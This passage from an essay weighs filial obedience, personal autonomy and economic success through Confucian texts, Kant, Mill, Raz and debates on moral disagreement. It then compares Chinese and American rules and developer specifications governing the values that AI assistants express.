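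Xunzi's son has to use his own judgement, but the same chapter condemns a son who refuses an order he could properly obey. The graduate could not cite it to defend choosing the animation studio, because her parents are not asking her to do anything wrong. She just wants something else. Autonomy would give her a right to refuse even reasonable requests, whereas Confucian remonstrance gives her a duty to object when her parents are wrong.

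Obeying parents can also conflict with obeying the state. In *論語 Lun Yu, the Analects of Confucius*, a duke boasts of a man so honest that he gave evidence against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that in his community, honest fathers and sons cover up for each other. A government therefore can't assume that filial piety will make citizens obey it.

Gratitude is one reason to obey an order that is neither wicked nor obviously wise, but a grateful daughter could repay her parents with money and visits and still choose her own job. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a better argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He held that one person has authority over another when the second would do better, by the standards that already apply to her, by following the first person's directions than by deciding for herself. For example, if a girl's mother is a pharmacist and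 tells her not to mix two medicines, the girl shouldn't mix them, and she needn't work out the chemistry first. This is real obedience because she acts on the instruction itself.

The argument is weaker for the graduate. Her parents may know more than she does about living through a recession, but probably less about animation. Raz also thought that deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well in some parts of life, and choosing a career seems to be one of them.

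Psychologists have found that filial piety combines two attitudes. *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety* (Bedford and Yeh, 2019) describes this model, which Yeh proposed in 2003 and tested with Bedford that year. Reciprocal filial piety is caring for one's parents out of affection and gratitude developed over years of living together. Authoritarian filial piety is giving up one's own wishes because parents rank higher in the family. A person can have both. The distinction may explain why almost all Chinese survey respondents accept a duty to care for elderly parents but very few list obedience among the most important things for a child to learn.

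Bedford and Yeh link reciprocal filial piety to Confucius's time, when they say the emphasis was on mutual affection. They link authoritarian filial piety to the period from the Han dynasty onward, beginning in 206 BCE, when the emphasis moved to submission, partly because emperors wanted fathers' authority to support their own. Today, people high in reciprocal filial piety tend to be more satisfied with life and better at understanding others, while those high in authoritarian filial piety tend to report more stress, anxiety and depression. These are correlations, so harsh parents may produce both the submission and the anxiety.

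The difference between these attitudes matters most when a parent's order is harmful. Suppose a father tells his adult daughter to stop taking her epilepsy medicine because he fears nobody will marry her if they find out. If she acts from affection, she can refuse, explain why and go on looking after him, but authoritarian filial piety requires her to obey.

Xunzi's exceptions don't obviously help her, because the father is in no danger himself, but other Confucian texts do. If filial piety begins with protecting the body her parents gave her, risking a seizure would violate it. In a story from the *Family Sayings of Confucius*, Zeng's father beat him unconscious with a heavy stick. Confucius was angry with Zeng for not running away, because by staying he had nearly made his father a killer.

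These texts rightly support the view that the daughter should keep taking the medicine, but their reasons are mainly about what she owes her father. A defender of autonomy would agree that she should, but would start with the fact that the seizures happen to her.

### Autonomy

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that moral law binds people only because their own reason can will it as a law for everyone. A graduate who takes the studio job just because she craves it is not acting autonomously in Kant's sense, because she is following a desire. Kant also held that because people can govern themselves by reason, nobody may treat another person merely as a tool. Parents would be doing this if they wanted their daughter to pass the examination only so that they could boast about her.

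John Stuart Mill defended autonomy more by its results. He argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people differ and that each has the strongest interest in her own life, so a single approved way of living will suit many of them badly. Someone who lets custom choose for her never exercises her judgement, and a society in which everyone follows custom can't find out whether there are better ways to live. Mill would have let the parents argue and plead with an adult daughter, but not force her. He didn't extend this freedom to children or to whole peoples he considered backward, and he held up China as a warning of what custom does to a civilisation. Critics who call autonomy a Western prejudice can fairly point to these views, though his main argument doesn't depend on them.

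Raz described an autonomous person as part author of her own life. She needs the mental abilities to plan it, freedom from coercion and manipulation, and enough worthwhile options. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with just enough food to keep him alive, who has no meaningful autonomy because he can decide when to eat, sleep or scratch his ear but nothing more important. Raz argued that people in modern societies can't do well without being able to choose, because those societies leave work and marriage largely to individual choice. He did not claim that every good life in history had to be autonomous. His argument is stronger in Chengdu, where a graduate has to apply for jobs, than it would have been in a village where families arranged both work and marriage.

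Critics have long complained that philosophers of autonomy picture an adult without parents, children or anyone else to consider. Feminist philosophers developed this complaint into an account called relational autonomy. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar edited a collection of essays on it, *Relational Autonomy*, in 2000. The modest version of the account is that people learn to judge for themselves from those who bring them up. Children get practice at this when their parents ask what they think and listen to the answer.

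The stronger version is that relationships are part of self-direction itself. When the graduate asks herself what kind of life she wants, being her parents' daughter may be among the things she cares about most. If she set that aside to discover what she "really" wanted, she would be asking what a different person wants. On this account, she can take the government post for her parents' sake and still direct her own life. But close ties can also stop a person from judging for herself, so relational philosophers need a way to distinguish those ties from the helpful ones.

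The hardest cases for defenders of autonomy involve people who choose to defer. Suppose a 40-year-old engineer turns down jobs, friends and a possible wife whenever his mother advises against them. Nobody threatens him, and he says he is happier this way. Kant would have been suspicious. In a 1784 essay, he blamed laziness and cowardice for people's readiness to let a book, a pastor or a doctor think for them. Mill would have left the engineer alone as long as he could still change his mind. But Mill opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up permanently.

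Some philosophers count the engineer as autonomous if he would still approve of deferring after thinking carefully about how he came to do it. But a man whose mother raised him to think his own wishes selfish might approve because of that upbringing. Marina Oshana therefore argues that people are not autonomous if someone else controls their lives, even if they gave up that control willingly. Her view avoids the problem, but it implies that many contented monks and soldiers are mistaken about their own lives.

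Andrea Westlund suggested in 2003 that autonomy depends on whether a person is prepared to answer for deferring to others. If a friend asks the engineer why he defers to his mother, he might say that she judges people well, that he has made bad choices alone and that he values her peace of mind above a better job. He is then directing his own life, even if he follows her wishes. If he can only repeat that she is his mother, and doesn't see why the question is his to answer, he probably isn't. Westlund's test seems fairer than the others to people who value obedience, since it doesn't require them to want independence. But it favours articulate people, since a shy man may have thought about his mother's advice for years and still have nothing to say when a friend challenges him.

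### Where the ideals conflict and depend on each other

In practice these ideals usually occur together. Weber's Puritans worked hard because they believed God had commanded it, so their success was a form of obedience. The same belief led them to resist fiercely when James I and Charles I permitted certain games on Sundays and Charles had ministers read out the order in church. Weber thought the kings were right to see the Puritans' strictness as a threat to royal authority.

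Success can also undermine the discipline that produced it. John Wesley, who founded Methodism in the eighteenth century, noticed that his followers became hard-working and thrifty, which made them rich, and that as they got richer they became proud and less religious. He didn't think he should tell them to stop working or saving, so he urged them to give away as much as they could.

Autonomy depends on some economic success. The woman who sells loans can think seriously about leaving because she owns her flat, while a colleague who owes three months' rent could hardly consider it. Autonomy also depends on some obedience, at least in childhood, since a toddler who ran into the road whenever she liked might not live long enough to make her own choices. And people who obey still need a way to disagree. Deng told Wallace that he wanted to retire but, as a Communist Party member, had to obey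 the party's decision, and that he was still trying to persuade the party to change its mind.

People within each society have long argued about how to balance success, obedience and autonomy. A Taoist text in Legge's *Text of Confucianism Part 01* reports that people commonly despised a son who agreed with everything his father said. It then mocks the same people for agreeing with every common opinion. In the twentieth century, Chinese Communist leaders attacked filial piety as a relic of feudalism. Psychologists in Chinese societies have since disagreed about whether filial piety harms people. David Ho found that it went with controlling, harsh parents and less creative children, while others found that it went with warmth and close families. Bedford and Yeh think both sides were right because they were measuring different parts of filial piety.

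The graduate's family could therefore have this whole argument without citing a Western book. Her father could quote the *Classic* on bringing honour to one's parents, and her mother could quote Xunzi on sons who refuse a reasonable order. The graduate could answer with the Taoist's remarks on people who agree with everything, and a cousin could recommend lying flat. An American family could have the same argument using Franklin, the commandment to honour one's father and mother, and Thoreau's account of leaving town to live by a pond.

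## Does the disagreement show that no answer is correct?

The graduate's relatives could argue for years without any of them making an obvious mistake, but that alone doesn't prove that no ranking of values is correct. If none were, nobody could accuse a developer of choosing the wrong one. Much of the disagreement about economic success seems to come from people's circumstances. Some of the disagreement about obedience probably goes deeper, but even deep disagreement may only mean that somebody is mistaken.

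### Mackie's argument

The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the best-known argument for this conclusion in *Ethics* (1977). He denied that there are objective moral facts, meaning facts about right and wrong that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. His argument from disagreement runs roughly like this:

1. Moral codes differ between societies, between periods and between groups within a society.
2. People's ways of life explain these differences better than the idea that everyone perceives objective moral facts but most people perceive them badly.
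3. So there are probably no objective moral facts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) recounts Mackie's example of monogamy, which he thought people approve of because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. He could have said something similar about filial piety. Where there are no pensions, old people depend on their children, so society will tend to praise children who obey their parents.

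Mackie knew that disagreement alone doesn't rule out facts, because scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree when they speculate from too little evidence. He found it harder to believe that monogamous and polygamous societies are looking at the same moral facts and one society sees them badly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there could still be moral facts even if ways of life explain moral codes. A boy may believe that smoking is harmful only because everyone at home believes it, but smoking is still harmful. Mackie's explanation does remove one reason for believing in moral facts, since it accounts for people's moral views without assuming that such facts exist.

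The argument also needs a link between moral facts and agreement. In 1987, David Wiggins proposed that if something is true, people will tend to agree on it in favourable circumstances. Moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, usually accept something similar, because facts that nobody could discover would be of little use. The question is then whether people would still disagree if they were well informed and impartial and had thought carefully.

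### Which disagreements would remain?

Realists expect that most moral disagreement would disappear, for reasons that the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias call "defusing explanations". *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) gives infanticide as a case where circumstances may explain the difference. Two societies could agree that killing is permissible only in extreme circumstances, but one might face such circumstances far more often. People may also disagree about facts, such as whether the death penalty deters murder, or favour the answer that suits them, as rich and poor people may when they argue about taxes.

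Circumstances explain much of the disagreement about economic success. If people put earning first when security is scarce, as Inglehart proposed, they may all accept the principle that people should make sure they can live before they pursue what they would like. Rich and poor parents who gave different advice for this reason would disagree no more than a man in Harbin who wears a heavy coat in January and a man in Hainan who doesn't.

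We can test this by imagining that the graduate inherits enough money to support herself and her parents for life. If her parents then tell her to take the job at the animation studio, they wanted the government salary for safety and never disagreed with her about basic values. If they still want her to sit the examination because a person ought to get ahead, they disagree with her, and even more with Luo Huazhong, who defended lying flat.

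But security can make people care less about earning in two ways. They may apply the same principle to a safer life, or growing up in safety may give them different basic values. Inglehart's idea that people keep the priorities they formed when young fits the second explanation better, since someone who still puts money first long after she has plenty is not just responding to her current circumstances.

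The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen found a value that seems to have outlasted the circumstances that produced it. White people in the American South are more likely than white northerners to think that a man is justified in answering an insult with violence. Nisbett and Cohen trace this to settlers from herding regions of Britain, where a man known to be dangerous was less likely to lose his animals to thieves. The attitude has survived even though herding has almost vanished from the South and southerners can call the police.

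The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes an experiment in which researchers wrote to employers across the United States as a job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version, the applicant had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were, but there was no regional difference for the thief.

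The employers had nothing to gain from excusing a stranger's violence, and northerners and southerners presumably agree about what counts as an insult. Critics reply that southerners may only disapprove of such violence less strongly, or forgive it more readily. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that a value will disappear once people no longer need it.

All three defusing explanations apply to obedience, but they don't explain all of the disagreement. The graduate's parents may believe, rightly or wrongly, that young people who follow their parents' advice end up happier. Both sides also have an interest in the result, since her parents may one day live partly on her salary and she wants to avoid work that bores her. But even if they agreed on the facts and were all impartial, her father might still say that his asking gives her a reason to sit the examination, and she might still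 deny it.

The graduate and her father would be closer to agreement if she accepted that his wishes counted for something and he accepted that her life was her own. They would then disagree only about how much weight to give each consideration. Fitzpatrick suggests that disagreements about how to apply shared values are less of a problem for realism. But an assistant advising the graduate would still have to decide how much weight to give her father's wishes.

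### The experiment about framing an innocent man

In 2008 Doris and Plakias discussed an unpublished experiment by Peng and colleagues that tested for disagreement between Chinese and American students. According to Fitzpatrick, Chinese undergraduates and American undergraduates of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish somebody immediately, the townspeople will riot and many people will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they prevent the riot by framing an innocent man.

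The researchers asked whether this was right. The Americans tended to say no, while the Chinese students tended to say yes and to hold the townspeople responsible for the innocent man's punishment.

To check whether a disagreement about facts could explain the result, the researchers also asked both groups whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would cause pain. The groups' answers did not differ significantly. Doris and Plakias added that the case was imaginary, so neither group had anything to gain. They concluded that some moral disagreement would probably survive even in ideal conditions.

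According to Stich, Rose and Machery in *Relativism & Experimental Philosophy*, few other researchers have checked for factual disagreement. Richard Brandt, who studied the Hopi people of the American Southwest in the 1950s, was an exception. He learned that Hopi children tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds often died, and that nobody objected. Brandt asked whether the Hopi thought that birds felt no pain, or that suffering animals received a reward after death, but he found no such beliefs.

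The framing experiment shows much less about China and the West than its result might suggest. It used one story and two groups of students, and the researchers didn't publish it. The factual questions may also have missed differences in what the students believed about the case. The Americans might have suspected that the truth would come out and cause a worse riot, while the Chinese students might have accepted the story's claim that the plan would work. *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that the answers reveal partiality, even though the case was imaginary.

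Fitzpatrick points out that the Chinese students' readiness to blame the townspeople suggests they thought the innocent man had been wronged. Both groups may have valued individual liberty and social harmony but weighed them differently. The result also does not show that Chinese people generally sacrifice individuals for the group. *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems* (Gold, Colman and Pulford, 2014) found that Chinese participants were less willing than British ones to sacrifice one person to save five.

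Stich and colleagues conclude that people in different groups often judge cases differently, but that experiments have not yet convincingly shown that their underlying principles differ. Two of them had earlier made a stronger claim. In *Moral Realism and Cross-Cultural Normative Diversity*, Machery, Kelly and Stich (2005) argued that a different set of cross-cultural findings revealed a fundamental moral disagreement, but they concluded only that *some* moral questions have no correct answer. The graduate's question might be one of those, but a study about framing an innocent man is poor evidence either way.

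### Realism

If realism is true, an assistant can be wrong about what the graduate should do, just as it can be wrong about the date of the examination. It can still give different graduates different advice, because the right choice may depend on a graduate's savings, talent and parents' health. Some realists accept that a few moral questions have no definite answer, for example because nobody can measure the values involved against each other.

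A developer who accepts realism still has to decide whose moral beliefs to trust. An executive in San Francisco and an official in Beijing could both be realists and each be sure that the other is wrong. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that your belief isn't knowledge if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. Some philosophers infer that both people should become less confident, while others think that a person who has reasoned well may keep her belief.

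The executive might also reflect that if she had grown up in Beijing, she could easily have reached the official's view by the same kind of thinking. This gives her a reason to doubt that her way of forming moral beliefs is reliable, though it doesn't prove her wrong.

She could consult moral philosophers, but they disagree too, despite years of studying one another's arguments. Almost all of them accept a few claims, such as that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children. A developer can rely on these claims with some confidence, but they won't help the graduate choose between the examination and the studio.

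### Relativism

Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, such as a society's moral code. Stich and colleagues break the view into four claims: standards vary, people cannot consistently accept more than one of them, nobody has a neutral way to choose between them, and truth therefore depends on whose standard applies. "She should sit the examination" could then be true by her parents' standard and false by her own.

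A developer who accepts this still has to choose a standard. If the assistant uses the majority view in the graduate's society, it must treat Luo as mistaken about lying flat merely because most people disagree with him. If it uses each person's own standard, it could tell the graduate's parents that she should sit the examination and tell her that she needn't, and both answers would be true. It would then be hard to explain what the family was arguing about. Some relativists reply that the conflict is between what the family members want rather than what they believe, since she can't both sit the examination and skip it.

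Relativism doesn't require societies to tolerate one another's values, as Bernard Williams explained in *Morality* (1972). "No society should impose its values on another" is itself a moral claim, so if relativism is correct, it is true only relative to some standards. A government whose moral code required it to spread its values abroad would be acting rightly by that code if it did so, and a relativist could criticise it only by using a different code.

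A developer may still have a good reason to be tolerant, but it has to come from her own moral code. Realists can be tolerant too, because they can hold that tolerance is objectively right and that knowing how the graduate should live gives nobody the right to make her live that way.

### Pluralistic relativism

David Wong defended a position between these two in *Natural Moralities* (2006). His view, pluralistic relativism, is that more than one morality is adequate, but not every morality is. Wong thinks morality exists to help people cooperate and to help each person lead a worthwhile life. Given human nature, some moral codes can't do this. A code that didn't require people to return help, for example, would fail because those who gave the most would eventually stop giving. Wong also rules out codes that depend on falsehoods to justify some people's subordination, such as a code that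 required women to obey men on the grounds that women couldn't reason.

More than one moral code passes these tests. One might centre on relationships and the good of the community, and another on individual rights and autonomy. People who live by either can usually see the point of the other's values, but they rank them differently, and Wong denies that one ranking is uniquely correct. He also thinks that every adequate morality must encourage people to stay on good terms with those they disagree with, because no community can avoid serious moral disagreement. He therefore defends a kind of tolerance based on what morality is for, and not on relativism alone.

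An assistant built on this view could refuse to support a code that fails Wong's tests. In the graduate's case, it could explain that a reasonable person might give more weight either to her parents or to her own plans. Wong's critics can object that he has chosen the purposes of morality to suit his conclusion. Someone who thinks morality exists to carry out God's commands would draw the limits elsewhere. Even if Wong is right about the limits, a developer can't use his theory to decide which of the adequate moralities should guide the assistant's default answer.

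Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) take a related view, which they call moral value pluralism, in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, a study of an early version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They distinguish it from relativism, which they say denies that there can be shared standards. They hold that several conflicting values can be legitimate without being equally good, and that one may deserve priority in a particular situation.

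A realist who doesn't know which ranking is correct might build almost the same assistant as a pluralistic relativist who thinks several are adequate. Both assistants would give the graduate the case for each choice and leave the decision to her. But the realist would have more reason to keep looking for an argument that shows which ranking is correct, because a realist thinks either the graduate or her father may be wrong.

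## What values do governments and developers require of AI systems?

China requires AI services to uphold a list of official values, and the United States government has told its agencies to buy only language models that meet its definition of neutrality. Both governments wrote these rules mainly to address political concerns, and neither rule specifies how an assistant should weigh economic success, obedience and autonomy when it advises a user. That leaves most of the choice to developers, and the two leading American ones have written specifications that favour letting users decide for themselves.

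### China's core socialist values

China's Communist Party set out the twelve core socialist values at its national congress in November 2012. Four are for the country (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four are for society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law), and four are for individual citizens (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness).

Prosperity, the first value on China's list, is a goal for the nation, and the Chinese word for it, *fuqiang*, combines wealth with strength. Its position doesn't necessarily mean that China puts economic success above everything else. A graduate who takes a badly paid job isn't obviously failing to uphold this value. Dedication, which means taking one's work seriously, is more relevant to her choice, but she could be as dedicated to animation as to tax administration.

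The list does not include obedience or filial piety, though a government can demand a good deal of obedience in the name of patriotism or harmony. It does include freedom and equality, so Chinese officials can't consistently dismiss either as a foreign value, though they may mean something different by freedom than Mill did. The list also gives no method for resolving conflicts between its values, such as those that often arise between freedom and harmony.

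The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have, since 15 August 2023, required anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service for the public in mainland China to uphold these values. The same clause forbids content that the law already prohibits, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and false and harmful information. Another clause requires developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, faith, sex, age, occupation and several other characteristics when they choose training data and design the system.

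The regulator's April 2023 draft was more demanding. It said that AI-generated content should "embody" core socialist values, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023). It is hard to see how some ordinary content, such as a recipe, could meet that standard. Under the final wording, a provider can probably comply by avoiding the forbidden content. The Measures also encourage "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content, but set no specific penalty for failing to produce it.

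### How China checks compliance

If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how workers labelled it. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report the problem. If the provider refuses to make corrections, regulators can order it to suspend its service. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. An Indian editor wrote in Global Times that 868 services had been filed by April 2026.

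The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that supports the filing process and took effect in November 2025, lists 31 types of risk in AI output. Eight of these count as violations of the core socialist values, and they closely follow the Measures' list of forbidden content. None of the eight concerns ambition, hard work, careers or parents.

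The standard describes how to test for these risks:

1. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with no fewer than 50 for each type of political or discriminatory content.
2. It puts questions to the model and checks the answers for any of the 31 risks.
3. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of them.
4. A separate bank of at least 500 questions checks that the model refuses what it should refuse.
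5. Another bank of at least 500 checks that it does not refuse acceptable questions, including ones about China's political system, history and culture.

A model could pass with up to 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. Providers also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. The "T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45654, means that it is recommended rather than compulsory. The editors of its English translation question how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

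An assistant could recommend either the civil service or the animation studio and pass these tests. It would have to answer her, since the standard allows refusals only for questions that are obviously extreme or that clearly invite illegal or unhealthy content. The requirement that providers make their models' output conform better to scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception" might influence which one it recommends. This requirement is about accuracy, but a cautious developer might apply it to advice too, and so favor whatever most Chinese parents would consider sensible.

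### Human-like AI

China added stricter rules for AI companions on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026, Japanese translation by a law firm) covers services that offer continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of talking. It would apply if the graduate talked most nights to a virtual older sister about her parents, but not if she asked an ordinary assistant to compare two jobs.

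Providers of these companions must not generate content that goes against the core socialist values, and their training data must conform to those values. The training data provisions of the 2023 Measures called for lawful and varied data but did not mention the values. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launching such a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

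Several of the new duties protect autonomy. Providers may not manipulate users psychologically into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or obstruct users who want to end the conversation. Other duties protect relationships by barring providers from flattering users so much that they become dependent on the companion and their relationships with real people suffer. If the virtual sister told the graduate every night that no one else understood her, the provider could be breaking the rules even if the graduate enjoyed hearing it.

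The rules give parents authority over minor children, but not adult ones. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use a companion, and providers may not offer virtual relatives or partners to anyone under 18. Providers must let parents see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, compares a draft of these rules with laws in New York and California. According to Xin, American law treats AI as a neutral tool and lets users decide what kind of relationship to have with it, intervening only for extreme dangers such as suicide. The Chinese approach builds values into the design and treats users as vulnerable people with families and communities around them. The contrast is useful but understates how much the American laws intervene. California's Senate Bill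 243, for example, requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours.

### The campaign against pessimism

The Chinese government has been much more willing to take sides about effort and success on social media. Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments* reports a two-month campaign that the internet regulator announced in September 2025. Its targets included "absolutist views" such as "hard work is useless" and "education is useless", along with jokes and memes encouraging people to belittle themselves. South China Morning Post's *China's online censors target short videos, artificial intelligence and 'pessimism'* reports that an earlier campaign was the first to name pessimism and also targeted the "wrong career values".

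Chinese authorities punished people for other opinions besides the claim that work is useless. Kuo's New York Times report, *Cheer up, or else. China cracks down on the haters and cynics*, says that two bloggers who recommended a life with less work and less pressure were blocked from gaining followers. Another influencer got into trouble after saying that it made financial sense not to marry or have children.

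Zhang Xuefeng, an education influencer with 65 million followers, often talked about how hard it was for graduates to find jobs. Wang (2025), in *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'*, reports that Zhang lost all his accounts on the first day of the campaign and got them back a month later. In his first livestream after that, he said that every university subject had great potential and could lead to a satisfying job. The authorities did not explain the ban or its end, so his change of message is only suggestive.

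The state broadcaster CCTV gave a reasonable defence of part of the campaign, saying that tiredness and anxiety were real and deserved respect, but that people should not amplify them to attract clicks. The regulator also targeted fake experts who made people anxious about jobs or education to sell them courses. Those sellers profit from people who compete too hard, so the campaign did not simply push everyone to compete more.

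Even so, it is good evidence that the state defends one side of the dispute over lying flat. Luo Huazhong's followers could still think a modest life was better, but some could no longer freely recommend it to a growing audience. The state seems more concerned with defending the belief that effort is rewarded than with defending wealth itself. Hu Chenfeng, whose videos drew attention to poverty and inequality, lost his accounts too. If effort is reliably rewarded, poor people have less reason to blame the government, and Kuo reports that Beijing fears pessimism could turn into criticism of the Party.

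The campaign covered social media, short videos and livestreams, and did not set rules for the advice that chatbots give. But the government links the mood that the campaign targeted to the same core socialist values. In November 2025, Xi Jinping told the Party's leaders to promote these values and cultivate a confident, rational and positive mentality online, as the People's Daily reported in *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十三次集体学习时强调* (2025). Wang argues that the campaign's criteria were so vague that platforms deleted or hid posts indiscriminately to be safe. An AI developer might similarly train its model never to recommend lying flat, although the AI rules don't require this.

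### The American order on "woke AI"

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It applies to large language models that federal agencies buy, so a company with no federal customers can ignore it. The order states that the government should be hesitant to regulate what AI models do in the private market.

The order sets two conditions. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the models' answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

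Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) is the only ideology the order describes in detail. It defines DEI to include distorting facts about race or sex, changing how people of different races or sexes appear in images, and discriminating by race or sex. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Few people would defend those images as historically accurate, but the definition also covers building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which social scientists study and argue about. A model that explained this research fairly would seem to meet the order's requirement to be truthful, but an official who considered the concepts dogma might say the model wasn't neutral.

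On 11 December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which explains how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must make both principles conditions of their contracts for language models. They should ask suppliers for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of how the model works, and should give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The order also tells agencies to make a supplier pay for removing its model if they end the contract because the supplier failed to comply and did not fix the problem.

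The American rule is easier to meet than it first appears because it exempts visible judgements. If a developer trained its model to reflect the view that adults should choose their own careers, someone could call that an ideological judgement, though the order is clearly aimed at other kinds. The order directs that suppliers be able to meet their duty of openness by disclosing such judgements in a specification or similar document, without publishing the model itself. In China, disclosure does not exempt a provider from the ban on separatist content.

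Chinese regulators instruct developers to take active steps against discrimination throughout a system's design, which is closer to a Western company's diversity policy than the American approach is. The American order forbids discrimination but treats some familiar methods of correcting it as a source of bias.

### What American developers require

OpenAI's Model Spec counts the user's autonomy among its aims. So does *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life, including ones Claude would not recommend. If she wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, a much more serious case than taking an insecure job, Claude should weigh her welfare but generally lean towards letting her choose.

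Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's choices without simply giving them whatever they want. Claude should avoid flattering users, isolating them from other people or encouraging unhealthy dependence. Chinese regulators imposed nearly the same duties on AI companions a few months later. Anthropic's test of healthy dependence is whether the user would approve of it on reflection, while the Chinese rules refer to damage to the user's real relationships.

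Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models to be neutral on questions where people disagree because of their values. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side and usually keeps quiet about personal opinions. It warns that this doesn't justify pretending the evidence is balanced when it isn't. OpenAI tells its models to describe the important views fairly and not to steer users towards an agenda. Both companies would probably have an assistant explain the case for the examination and for the studio, then leave the graduate to decide.

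The companies handle cultural difference in less detail. Under OpenAI's specification, a model should draw on views from around the world when a controversy is global, and start from the relevant region when a subject is specific to one. The graduate's question could fall under either rule, because the examination is Chinese but young people everywhere disagree with their parents about work. Starting from the region doesn't settle much, because her neighbours in Chengdu disagree with one another. Anthropic asks Claude to act in ways that people with very different outlooks could reasonably accept, and to be wary of making the world's cultures more alike, but leaves Claude to work out how.

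When instructions conflict, Anthropic tells Claude to trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that build on Claude, then users. This is much the same order as OpenAI's, but Anthropic says it is not a strict hierarchy. A business can limit Claude to selling examination courses, but cannot turn it against users' basic interests. OpenAI also protects users from some instructions a business might give. Anthropic goes further by telling Claude to refuse seriously unethical requests even from Anthropic.

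Neither ranking includes parents. If the graduate asks the question, her mother's wishes count only as part of the situation she describes. If her mother asks how to persuade her to sit the examination, the mother is the user and the assistant should help her, though not to deceive or manipulate anyone. The same model could therefore help both of them prepare for the same argument. Confucius would have started with what a daughter and a mother owe each other, regardless of which one was the user.

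The national standard is a partial Chinese counterpart to these documents. The State Administration for Market Regulation lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax among its drafters. The standard is a shared list of what their systems must avoid, with much less guidance than the American specifications on how to advise someone and none on what to do when a user's wishes conflict with her family's.

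### Is economic success a Western value too?

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A critic might say that OpenAI would be inconsistent if it called China materialistic, because its own definition of AGI is based on economic value.

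Taken alone, the definition measures only ability, so a system that could do every job in a tax office could still advise the graduate not to work there. Paid jobs are a convenient test of ability because people usually pay for work that is useful and that they can't easily do themselves.

But what developers measure affects what they build. Economists usually count a nurse's paid care for an old man as part of the economy, but not his daughter's unpaid care. A company trying to meet the charter's definition has more reason to improve its models at accounting than at helping a family look after an elderly relative. Its systems might then become better at helping people earn money than at helping them with the rest of their lives. The systems could have this bias in their abilities even if they never said that money matters most.

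The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on this definition. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI. The profit test is good evidence of what the two companies wanted from each other, but it provides little evidence of what their models would say to a graduate.

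OpenAI's specification excludes revenue for OpenAI from the model's goals, and Anthropic does not want Claude to value Anthropic's commercial success for its own sake. Both companies still need paying customers, which could influence how they train their models in ways the documents don't mention. Anthropic comes closest to praising economic success when it says that a person who finishes her work faster is often better able to direct her own life, but it values productivity there because it supports autonomy.

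In the documents, economic success is a measure of capability and a motive for the companies, but not an ideal that their models should promote. China's official list of values does include prosperity, though this refers to national prosperity.

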